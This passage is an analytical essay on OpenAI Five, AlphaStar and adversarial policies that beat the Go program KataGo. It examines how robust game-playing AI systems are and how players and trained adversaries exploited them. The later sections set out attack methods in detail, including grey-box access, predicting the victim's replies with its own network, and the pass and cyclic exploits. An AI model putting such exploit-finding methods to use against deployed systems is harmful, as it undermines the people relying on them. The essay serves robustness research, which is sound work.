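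The small pool also made much of the professionals' knowledge useless. OpenAI spent several weeks training Five with up to 25 heroes, but its play with the new ones only reached about the level of the top 5% of players, so OpenAI went back to 17. In a later experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by about 20%. Berner and colleagues suggested that a larger pool might need only about 20% more training to reach a similar level. The failed attempt with 25 heroes is a reason to doubt this, and OpenAI retired Five from competition without settling the question.

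OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the game at each step, including positions, health and items. A human has to click around the map to find some of the same information. This probably helped Five coordinate its heroes in large fights, though Berner and colleagues did not think it distorted the comparison with humans much. Reaction time is less likely to have decided games, because OpenAI saw no change in how Five played when it slowed Five's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds.

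Some of the simplifications made Five weaker. Programmers wrote fixed rules for buying items and using the courier instead of leaving those choices to the network, and opponents could learn to exploit the rules. But the ban on summons and illusions probably protected Five. These extra units can let a player threaten one part of the map while the hero is somewhere else, and Five later proved bad at defending against attacks in several places.

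OG's players thought they could learn to beat OpenAI Five. After the match, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said that his team would win at least one of another five games, and that over 50 games it would start winning "very very reliably". OG never played that many games against OpenAI Five, though the public played thousands.

### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could sign up to play against Five online, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) wanted to find out how exploitable Five was and whether anyone could beat it reliably. Five did not learn during the event (WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*), so a strategy that beat it once had a good chance of working again.

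In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, but this includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some of them right after a bad draft. In the games that people finished, Five had 4,075 wins and 42 losses. The loss rate therefore depends on which games are included:

- All games: 42 / 7,257 = 0.6%
- Completed games: 42 / (4,075 + 42) = 1.0%

Most people who gave up were probably losing, so it is reasonable to count most abandoned games as wins for Five. But a few people left for technical or personal reasons, and a game abandoned after the draft is weak evidence of how well Five could play it.

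The 99.4% is also a share of games, not of people. The GamesBeat headline *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives it as a share of players, and Berner and colleagues make the same mistake in one passage. The error makes little difference here, since 29 teams, or 0.9% of those that took part, won at least once.

How the losses were distributed matters more than the slip. One team won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team spread out, attacked along different lanes and refused to fight Five's heroes as a group. The players killed creeps before the creeps could reach their base, which made its buildings much harder to destroy. They used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. Once they exposed the Ancient, they destroyed it quickly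 with items chosen for damaging buildings, because Five reacted too slowly to defend it.

If 29 teams shared 42 wins, 13 of the wins were repeats, and this team had at least nine of those. So at most four other teams won more than once, and repeat winners account for between 14 and 18 of OpenAI Five's losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that three other teams had won three in a row, which is inconsistent with these totals. It is unclear whether the other repeat winners used the same strategy each time. Only ten losses, about a quarter of the total, can be confidently attributed to one repeated strategy.

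Early in the event, when Five had lost nine games, Brockman said that nobody had yet beaten it twice in a row, and asked whether top teams could learn to beat it consistently (Vice's *We Will Win*). Those ten straight wins show that by the end at least one team could. A team with a 1% chance in each game would essentially never win ten in a row, and even a team with a 50% chance would do it only once in 1,024 attempts.

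### Did the Arena show that AI could be made robust?

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems "will be able to be made robust and hard to subvert".

OpenAI Five's win rate is poor evidence of whether it had exploitable weaknesses, because the rate is an average over whoever happened to play. If one game in 500 were against a team with a strategy that always worked, and Five won all the others, it would win 99.8% of its games and still have no defence against that strategy. In the Arena, the one opponent that had worked out how to beat Five won ten games in a row, but those were only 0.14% of the games played. Without them, Five's win rate would have been 99.6% instead of 99.4%.

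People who want to break a system in real use deliberately look for a weakness, and once someone finds one, others can copy it. Dota players were already sharing Five's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, but they had only four days and had to search by hand, whereas researchers later trained programs to find the weaknesses of Go systems.

Brockman's claim looks better if the Arena is treated as a test of how hard Five's weaknesses were to find. In 2017, non-professionals used fairly simple tricks to win all 50 prizes in a night. The first win against Five took more than six hours and 459 games, and went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. The 115 players who beat Five had an average rating of 6,500, higher than about 99% of Dota players. If there had been a trick so easy that one team in a thousand would find it and win, there was only about a 4% chance that none of the 3,193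 teams would do so. This is fairly good evidence that Five had no very simple weakness, which is close to what Brockman said. He also claimed only that future systems could be made robust, which could be true even if Five was not.

But this defence supports a claim about Five much better than one about future systems. Someone who expected every trained system to have serious hidden weaknesses would also have predicted that most casual players would lose and a few determined ones would find a way to win, so the Arena should have changed that person's mind very little. Making a weakness harder to find is progress, but it is less reassuring if one skilled group can find it and show everyone else how to use it.

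### The announcements and the 2019 paper

OpenAI made bolder claims about general AI in its announcements than in its paper. In June 2018, it said it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games" (OpenAI, 2018). After the Benchmark, it called Five a step towards AI that could handle the complexity and uncertainty of the real world.

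Berner and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that winning one match against the champions "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges human players can pose, and gave this as their reason for holding the Arena. They reported the Arena's results without Brockman's conclusion about future systems, and explained in a footnote how they had counted abandoned games. They offered the method's wider use as a hypothesis and limited it to zero-sum contests between two teams. It must also be possible to run hundreds of thousands of simulations of the contest at once, and few real-world tasks meet these conditions.

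The paper lists the missing heroes and items in its description of the game, but its abstract doesn't mention them and presents the win over OG as proof that self-play can reach superhuman performance on a difficult task. Five's run of wins makes "superhuman" a fair description of its ordinary play with 17 heroes, but nobody tested it on the full game.

OpenAI had better evidence for its claim about computing power. Its researchers had expected to need new algorithms for a game where plans can take many minutes to produce results, but an existing learning method kept improving as they gave it more computing power. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost at The International, though the test used newer game rules that favoured the later version. OpenAI had also used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. Forecasters who dismissed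 Five because it played with only 17 heroes would have missed this reason to expect more from existing methods.

Five had needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, which was also a reason for caution. OpenAI acknowledged that a system often can't get that much experience outside a game or simulation.

Later accounts sometimes get the basic history wrong. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) places OpenAI Five's victory over OG at The International 2018, where Five played two games and lost both.

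## AlphaStar and the comparison with human StarCraft players

In January 2019, three months before OpenAI Five beat OG, DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that had beaten two professionals at StarCraft II. In this strategy game, each of two players chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings. The players act at the same time and can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. DeepMind kept the game's full rules, whereas OpenAI had simplified those of Dota 2. Observers disputed whether AlphaStar had seen and controlled the game on the same terms as its opponents.

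### The matches shown in January 2019

On 24 January 2019 DeepMind broadcast recordings of ten games that it had kept secret since December. AlphaStar had won all ten, five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), called the system the first AI to defeat a top professional and stressed that it had played "without any game restrictions".

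AlphaStar played under the game's full rules, but it could play only as Protoss, against Protoss, on one map. TLO, who normally plays Zerg, had practised about a hundred games as Protoss. Synced (2019) reported that he described his Protoss play as "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of players. MaNa was a much better test because he specialised in Protoss and DeepMind ranked him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

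AlphaStar also received a list of every visible unit on the whole map at once, whereas a person sees one screenful in detail and has to move the camera to see the rest. DeepMind later trained a version that also had to move a camera. MaNa beat it live during the broadcast by repeatedly harassing its base, which it never learned to defend sensibly.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa 2019, AI Impacts) considers three explanations for this loss. First, AlphaStar may have struggled with the camera, as it seemed less likely to split its army than before. Second, it may have needed more training. It had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against those stronger agents. Third, every version may have had weaknesses that a skilled player could find within a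 few games, and MaNa found one in his sixth. Korzekwa thought the first two explanations mattered most but could not rule out the third, and one game is not enough evidence to distinguish between them.

### Actions per minute and useful actions

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. According to DeepMind, AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in the recorded matches, while its opponents MaNa and TLO averaged 390 and 678. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". Many players who watched the replays disagreed. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that special key settings had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

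Actions per minute (APM) counts every command, whether or not it does anything. Professionals often tap keys to switch back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders. When Korzekwa added pointless commands to his own play, his average APM rose from 50 to 130, and he played about as well as before.

An average also doesn't show when the actions happen. Suppose two players each give 240 commands in a minute that includes a five-second fight. The first gives a steady four a second, which makes 20 during the fight, while the second gives 50 during the fight and 190 in the remaining 55 seconds. The second player gives two and a half times as many commands during the fight, or five times as many useful ones if half of the first player's commands are repeats and none of the second player's are.

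AlphaStar's limits on actions per minute (APM) allowed short bursts of rapid actions. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said in a public question-and-answer session that the caps were 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. The first cap allowed up to 50 actions in five seconds.

Korzekwa went through the replays to see what each player was doing at top speed. In the second game, MaNa had a higher average than AlphaStar (270 to 180 actions per minute) and a higher five-second peak (615 to 495). But MaNa peaked early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, whereas AlphaStar peaked in the battle that probably decided the game, while moving units individually, targeting vulnerable ones and timing special abilities.

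Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's fights with 15 games between professionals. The humans often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar's combat APM peaked at nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a fight, and his software's event times were off by a few seconds.

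*Did AlphaStar just click faster?* repeats a higher estimate, Aleksi Pietikäinen's claim that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time. Different ways of counting may explain some of the gap, because the game can count one of AlphaStar's actions as several. Pietikäinen also made a plausible guess, quoted by Boing Boing, that AlphaStar had learned useless clicking from human games and that DeepMind had set the cap high to allow for it.

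A former grandmaster, commenting on a repost of *the unexpected difficulty of comparing alphastar to humans*, made a good case that AlphaStar's speed was partly speed of thought, because people can click fast enough to make its moves but can't work out quickly enough what to click. But thinking fast about many small fights is different from planning a whole game well, and the wins over MaNa were better evidence of fast thinking than of good planning.

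### The October test

Over the summer, DeepMind tested a new version under tighter limits worked out with professional players and staff of Blizzard, the game's publisher. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published the results in October in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). AlphaStar now had to view the game through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could not respond immediately to an attack that came between looks.

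AlphaStar still differed from human players in that it could select any combination of its units and read details, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, that a person has to remember or work out. TLO judged the new conditions fair, but he had advised the project and was a co-author of the paper.

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against European players who had agreed to take part. It played as and against each of the game's three races, on four maps. Battle.net matched it with opponents by rating, as it does for human players. In an earlier round, players had noticed three accounts with the same number of games and worked out that they belonged to AlphaStar. DeepMind then stopped that round and spread the final games over more accounts.

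The table gives the final results. Effective actions exclude some redundant actions, and the peak is the level a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race played | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Ranked players below it | Average effective actions per minute (AlphaStar / humans) | Peak (AlphaStar / humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 |
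| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 |

AlphaStar now averaged slightly more actions per minute than its opponents but had much lower peaks, the reverse of the pattern in January. The human peaks still include easy actions, such as holding down a key to train many units, so AlphaStar may have kept some advantage in fights. But it could no longer save up its actions for a burst, as it had against MaNa.

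Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the limits affected play. In a simplified setup, halving the cap on actions lowered AlphaStar's rating by only 4 Elo points. Removing the cap lowered it by 148, possibly because the agents spent their training on fast fighting instead of strategy. This suggests that AlphaStar didn't depend on speed, but those games were against other AI agents, and extra speed may be worth more against people. The camera limit had a clearer effect. An early version trained only to imitate people won 96% of its games against a built-in opponent when it played without the camera limit, and 87% with it.

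### What "Grandmaster" means

In StarCraft II, Grandmaster is a league for the top 200 players in each region, and players can drop out of it, whereas a chess grandmaster holds the title for life. Europe had about 90,000 ranked players, so being better than 99.8% of them leaves about 180 ahead. The BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2* reported that DeepMind acknowledged 50 to 100 players on the game's online service were still better than AlphaStar.

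Vinyals and colleagues put TLO's rating at 6,334, higher than AlphaStar's with any race. By their formula, AlphaStar would have won about 46% of games against him as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. The January version had beaten him 5–0, but he was playing his weaker race and the agent had looser limits.

AlphaStar was therefore not superhuman in October, although Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, called it "essentially superhuman" in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University in Canada, told the same reporter it was "not yet even close" to a world champion's level.

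The October ratings also weaken DeepMind's explanation of the January wins. DeepMind had argued that the whole-map view hardly mattered because its camera version scored over 7,000 on an internal scale, almost as high as the version without a camera. But that scale was a poor guide to results against people. A later version with 44 days of training reached only 6,275 against human opponents. The tighter limits, the harder task of facing all three races and inflated internal ratings could each explain the drop.

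### How league training works

Plain self-play is risky in StarCraft because many strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's answer was *league training*, in which a population of agents train against one another with different goals. Vinyals and colleagues describe it in detail:

1. A network learns to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. On Battle.net, this version was already better than 84% of players.
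2. Twelve copies of it start learning from wins and losses. Three are *main agents*, one for each race, three are *main exploiters* and six are *league exploiters*. The system regularly saves frozen copies of them all, which stay in the league as opponents. By the end there were almost 900.
3. The main agents try to beat everyone. They play about 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against frozen players and 15% against past exploiters and players they have forgotten how to beat.
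4. The main exploiters try to beat only the main agents. Once an exploiter beats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the league. It then resets the exploiter to the imitation network so that it can look for another weakness.
5. The league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. The system adds copies of them in a similar way, but resets them only a quarter of the time.
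6. The main agents meet the frozen exploiters in later games and learn to beat them. The system never resets the main agents, so they can build on what they have learned.

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar*, from October 2019, compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing that player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

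When an AlphaStar main agent trains against frozen players, it meets each one with a probability proportional to (1 − p)^k, where p is its chance of beating that player and k controls how strongly the selection favours hard opponents. If k is 2, an opponent it beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, one it beats 90% of the time has 0.01, and one it always beats has 0. If the agent met all opponents equally often, it could ignore a rare strategy that always defeated it, because those losses would barely change its average win rate. Weighting by difficulty shifts training from average-case towards worst-case performance.

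Human games were essential to AlphaStar's training. In the simplified setup, agents trained without them reached 149 Elo points, compared with 1,540 for the standard version with human data. A program that does nothing scores zero on this scale. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, told the BBC that finding good strategies without a guide would be like looking for a needle in a haystack. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, but DeepMind could not yet repeat this in StarCraft.

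### How much the exploiters helped

DeepMind tested how much the exploiters contributed by leaving them out. With only main agents, the best agents reached 1,540 points. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A second measure compares whole populations, each playing its best mix of strategies, so a population with an obvious weakness scores badly. With the same additions, this score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The gains are large, although the tests used only one map and one race, with much less training than the full system.

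In the full league, the main agents did steadily better against 17 hand-picked strategies that were not part of their training. Vinyals and colleagues also counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. This is good evidence that the main agents were not just cycling through the same strategies.

The main exploiters did worse as training went on, and Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. The decline could also mean that the exploiters were not good enough. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt the league with far less computing power, found that standard exploiters could not keep up with the main agent, so it had to give them more specialised starting points.

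*FightLadder* (2024), a later test on fighting games, reports that league training improved robustness somewhat, but a new exploiter trained against a fixed league agent still won about 94% of the time. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks. League training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, but these agents had much less training than AlphaStar, so the result doesn't show that AlphaStar was as weak.

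### Weaknesses that people found

In January DeepMind had said that league training "finds the approaches that are most reliable and least likely to go wrong", and hoped it would help make AI safer in fields such as energy. But human players kept finding odd behaviour in AlphaStar. Korzekwa looked at replays from accounts that players believed were AlphaStar's, and saw it wall itself into its own base, crowd its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stick with failing tactics. Raza Sekha, one of Britain's top players, told the BBC about a game in which AlphaStar did not adapt to an army of only flying units and lost. MaNa said in DeepMind's October post that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

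These reports suggest but do not prove that AlphaStar had weaknesses players could exploit repeatedly. Nobody is known to have beaten the final version again and again with one trick, the way one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. Players had little chance to try this in the anonymous test, because they did not know when they were facing AlphaStar and could not ask for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the test did not directly measure how well players could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

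*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results from repeated play in a simpler online strategy game. Its agent won 189 of 256 games (74%) against the player whom the game's community regards as the best ever. Over that many games, the player had a good chance of finding an easy, reliable trick if one existed. The result is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's 90 anonymous games, although it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

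### How people read the two results

The January headlines were bolder. Stokel-Walker (2019), in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, wrote that AI "now has the better of us" at the game. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best* ranked it among the top Protoss players. Some reports were more careful. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* noted that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind removed its zoomed-out view. In October, Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) had a narrower, more accurate headline.

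AlphaStar's 61–29 record in October is much better evidence of how well it played than its earlier 10–1 record. The October record came from more games, under tighter limits, against opponents chosen by a rating system designed to produce even matches, so the lower win rate doesn't show that AlphaStar had got worse.

The January result still entered data that forecasters use. In a table of how long AI took to cross the human range in different games, Korzekwa (2020) dated superhuman StarCraft play to 2018, while noting how quickly AlphaStar could give commands. Judged by the October test, AI had not reached that level even in 2019. The error may be only a few years, because *SCC*, a 2021 paper on another StarCraft agent, reports wins over top professionals at a live event with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation.

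AlphaStar's success does not seem to have surprised people much. In a small survey that Korzekwa ran after the broadcast, the 20 respondents had on average expected such a result about nine months later than it came. Forecasters who had expected it that soon had little reason to change their timelines. Korzekwa thought the matches meant either that AI could now plan ahead and balance competing goals, or that StarCraft required less of this than people had assumed.

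Later progress suggests that skill at StarCraft is a poor measure of general ability. In *JEV-Star* (2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-6, paired with a fast controller, won two games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. Before AlphaStar's league training began, DeepMind's imitation agent had already beaten the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays about as well as a mid-ranking human, in 95% of games. GPT-6 can do a far wider range of tasks than AlphaStar could, but nobody has shown it playing StarCraft nearly as well.

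## How weak opponents learned to beat the strongest Go programs

Human players had limited chances to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. A computer can search much more thoroughly because it can play the same fixed system hundreds of thousands of times. The result is an *adversarial policy*, a strategy trained only to beat one particular system, called the *victim*. Such a policy often doesn't play the game well. In 2022 and 2023, this method produced opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, but lost to beginners.

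### Attacks on simulated robots and on AlphaZero

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used an early version of the attack against simulated humanoid robots that had learned simple contests by self-play. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by the same self-play won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, even though it dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

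To find out why this worked, the team hid the blocker from the runner by always reporting it at a typical starting position. The runner then beat the fallen blocker 99% of the time. Against the ordinary blocker, which it did have to dodge, it did worse than before and lost 78% of its games. The fallen blocker had therefore been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way. A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of the time, so the training must have found particular poses that disrupted the runner.

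The method did not always work. In a sumo contest, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the other two did better against it than against ordinary opponents. Retraining a victim against its adversary fixed that weakness, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physical interference.

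These robots were far worse than people at running and wrestling, so a really strong player might not have such weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) tested a much stronger program, a faithful copy of AlphaZero playing Go. They reasoned that once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the best reply becomes a one-player problem, so a learning program can search for a close approximation.

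Researchers attacked two versions of AlphaZero whose networks had learned to predict the winner in different ways. The stronger version won about 77% of its games against the other. An adversary trained against the stronger version beat it about 40% of the time, while one trained against the weaker version won 20%. The usual way to choose between two programs is to play them against each other, which here would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

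The adversaries in that comparison trained directly against AlphaZero with 800 visits per move. When an adversary instead trained against AlphaZero with one visit per move and moved up to 800 in stages, its win rate rose to around 90%. Based on the graph of the training run, Wang and colleagues break this down into 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

It is unclear how strong this copy of AlphaZero was, because it had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of comparisons with other programs, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best human. KataGo allowed a cleaner test because its lead over the best human players is much larger and anyone can download it.

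### How the attack on KataGo works

In *David beats Go-liath*, Gary Marcus quotes a message from Adam Gleave, who managed the project. Gleave said the team first built a board position by hand that KataGo "totally misevaluated" and took this as a sign of major blind spots.

 

Wang and colleagues then froze the victim, the strongest KataGo network of the time, so that it could not learn from its losses. The attackers could give it any position and see how it evaluated the board and which moves it rated highest, but they could not see the numbers inside the network. The researchers call this grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it.

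The adversary was a new, much smaller network that needed about a fiftieth of KataGo's computation to evaluate a position. It started from random values and learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo, and the aim was to find KataGo's weaknesses.

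The adversary also searched differently from an ordinary Go program. An ordinary program's search assumes that the opponent will choose moves the same way the program does, while the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves. Suppose a plan wins if the opponent overlooks a threat and loses if the opponent answers it. An ordinary search assumes the opponent will answer the threat, so it scores the plan close to 0. If KataGo's network puts a 90% probability on moves that overlook the threat, the adversary's search scores the same plan at about 0.9, and the adversary will pursue it.

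This shortcut predicts KataGo's replies well only when KataGo plays without search. The team also tried a more accurate version that ran KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The shortcut was good enough in most of the tests.

An adversary that played only the strongest KataGo network from the start would lose every game and learn little, so training began with old, weak networks. The adversary moved up to a stronger network whenever it was winning more than half its games. For the later of the two attacks, the team then increased the strongest network's search in steps, from no search to 131,072 visits per move.

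### The pass attack

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty. When the opponent fills the last empty point, the whole group is removed. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which of the remaining stones could not escape capture, remove them and count the score.

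Programs can't negotiate like this, so they use a fixed scoring rule. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. KataGo's version first removes stones that an algorithm can prove are dead, but leaves those that might survive if the other side stopped defending.

The first adversary took one corner of the board and let KataGo have nearly everything else. It placed a few stones in KataGo's area, where any human player would have counted them as lost, and then passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Because of the stray stones, the empty area around them counted for neither player, and the adversary won with its corner.

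This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After placing its last stone, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

Many Go players were unimpressed. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some doubted the attack was a real exploit, since it works only under computer rules. Others suggested that KataGo had passed because the game was plainly over, as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the features that make KataGo play more like a human. KataGo also receives the scoring rules as input, and it lost under rules that were at least as common in its training as any others.

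The pass attack is good evidence that the software had a fault, but weaker evidence that KataGo was bad at Go, because KataGo would have won these games easily under human scoring. The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The more accurate version of the adversary won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits and 8% when it used 16, and Wang and colleagues could not make the attack work at 32 or more. They estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so the pass attack never beat a superhuman version.

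Without search, KataGo could lose even to very weak opponents. A network from about a quarter of the way through its training lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random and passed when that would win.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. The team repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and this time the adversary found a strategy that does not depend on the scoring rules.

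The adversary starts by building a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, but the ring needs empty points next to it to survive. While KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary slowly builds a wall around the outside. Eventually the adversary fills the last of those points and captures the entire ring.

One game the team analysed shows how slowly this attack develops. KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would have agreed. The adversary began its small group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it didn't play them and lost the ring.

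In most games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that such programs can't properly judge groups that loop back on themselves. The board has to be big enough for a loop, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

The table gives the main results. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move in all of these games.

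| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No search | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic, patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Cyclic, patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic, normal KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic, normal KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Cyclic, normal KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The games against normal KataGo matter because the patch sometimes forces KataGo to make bad moves, which an adversary might have been exploiting. The figures for very deep search are less exact. The adversary won 36 of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, so its true win rate could be from about 58% to 83%. KataGo lost most of those games even though that much search takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

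When the attack failed, the adversary lost heavily. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it beat KataGo at 4,096 visits by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes capture.

Training the cyclic adversary took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, equivalent to running a single graphics chip for about six years. Most of that computing was used to run KataGo's deep searches, and the adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo had played. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. An ordinary player would not use this much computing for fun, which may be part of the reason nobody is known to have found the weakness in the three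 years since KataGo's release.

### Why looking further ahead did not save KataGo

In principle, unlimited search would expose any trap. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Search helps, but the adversary also adapted to it. About 220 million steps into its training, the adversary was using a different trick, involving large groups already short of empty points, to win when KataGo played without search. That trick hardly ever worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary settled on the rings only after more training against victims that searched further.

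The opponent also learned to induce KataGo's fatal mistake earlier. In its wins against KataGo with little search, the mistake came about 6 moves before the ring could be captured, and in its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, about 8 moves before. Two extra moves make a large difference because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. KataGo was then given a billion visits to find the right move in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

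A likely reason is that the network guides the search. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search mostly explores other parts of the board and can correct the mistake only if it happens to find the capture.

### Beginners beat the program that beats KataGo

An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo can still be a weak Go player, which suggests that it exploits a specific weakness. To check the adversaries' strength, Tony Wang, a novice, played them himself. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250. The cyclic adversary also played the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ended with a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

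A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Some researchers had expected such non-transitivity to have mostly disappeared at this level of play. The comparison slightly understates the adversary's strength, because it chose its moves on the assumption that human opponents would reply as KataGo would. Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model of people would have helped it much, since it did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

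The comparison between KataGo and professionals is the least direct. It relies on games between programs and on the record of another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. By this estimate, KataGo with 512 visits would be over 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human, enough to win about 97% of their games. The estimate assumes that playing strength is transitive, which the adversary's wins show is not always true. But nobody had trained the other programs to exploit each other, and the estimated gap is so wide that a moderate error would not eliminate it.

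### Other programs, and Kellin Pelrine's games

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. Gleave, McLean and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games. But the low win rates left it unclear whether the other programs had the same weakness to the same degree.

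A human turned out to be much better at carrying the trick from one program to another. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, is an American amateur one level below the top amateur rank, according to a Financial Times story from February 2023 that the American Go Association passed on to its readers. He studied the adversary's games and then played without any help from a computer. The project's page of *Human games* lists his results:

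- He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move.
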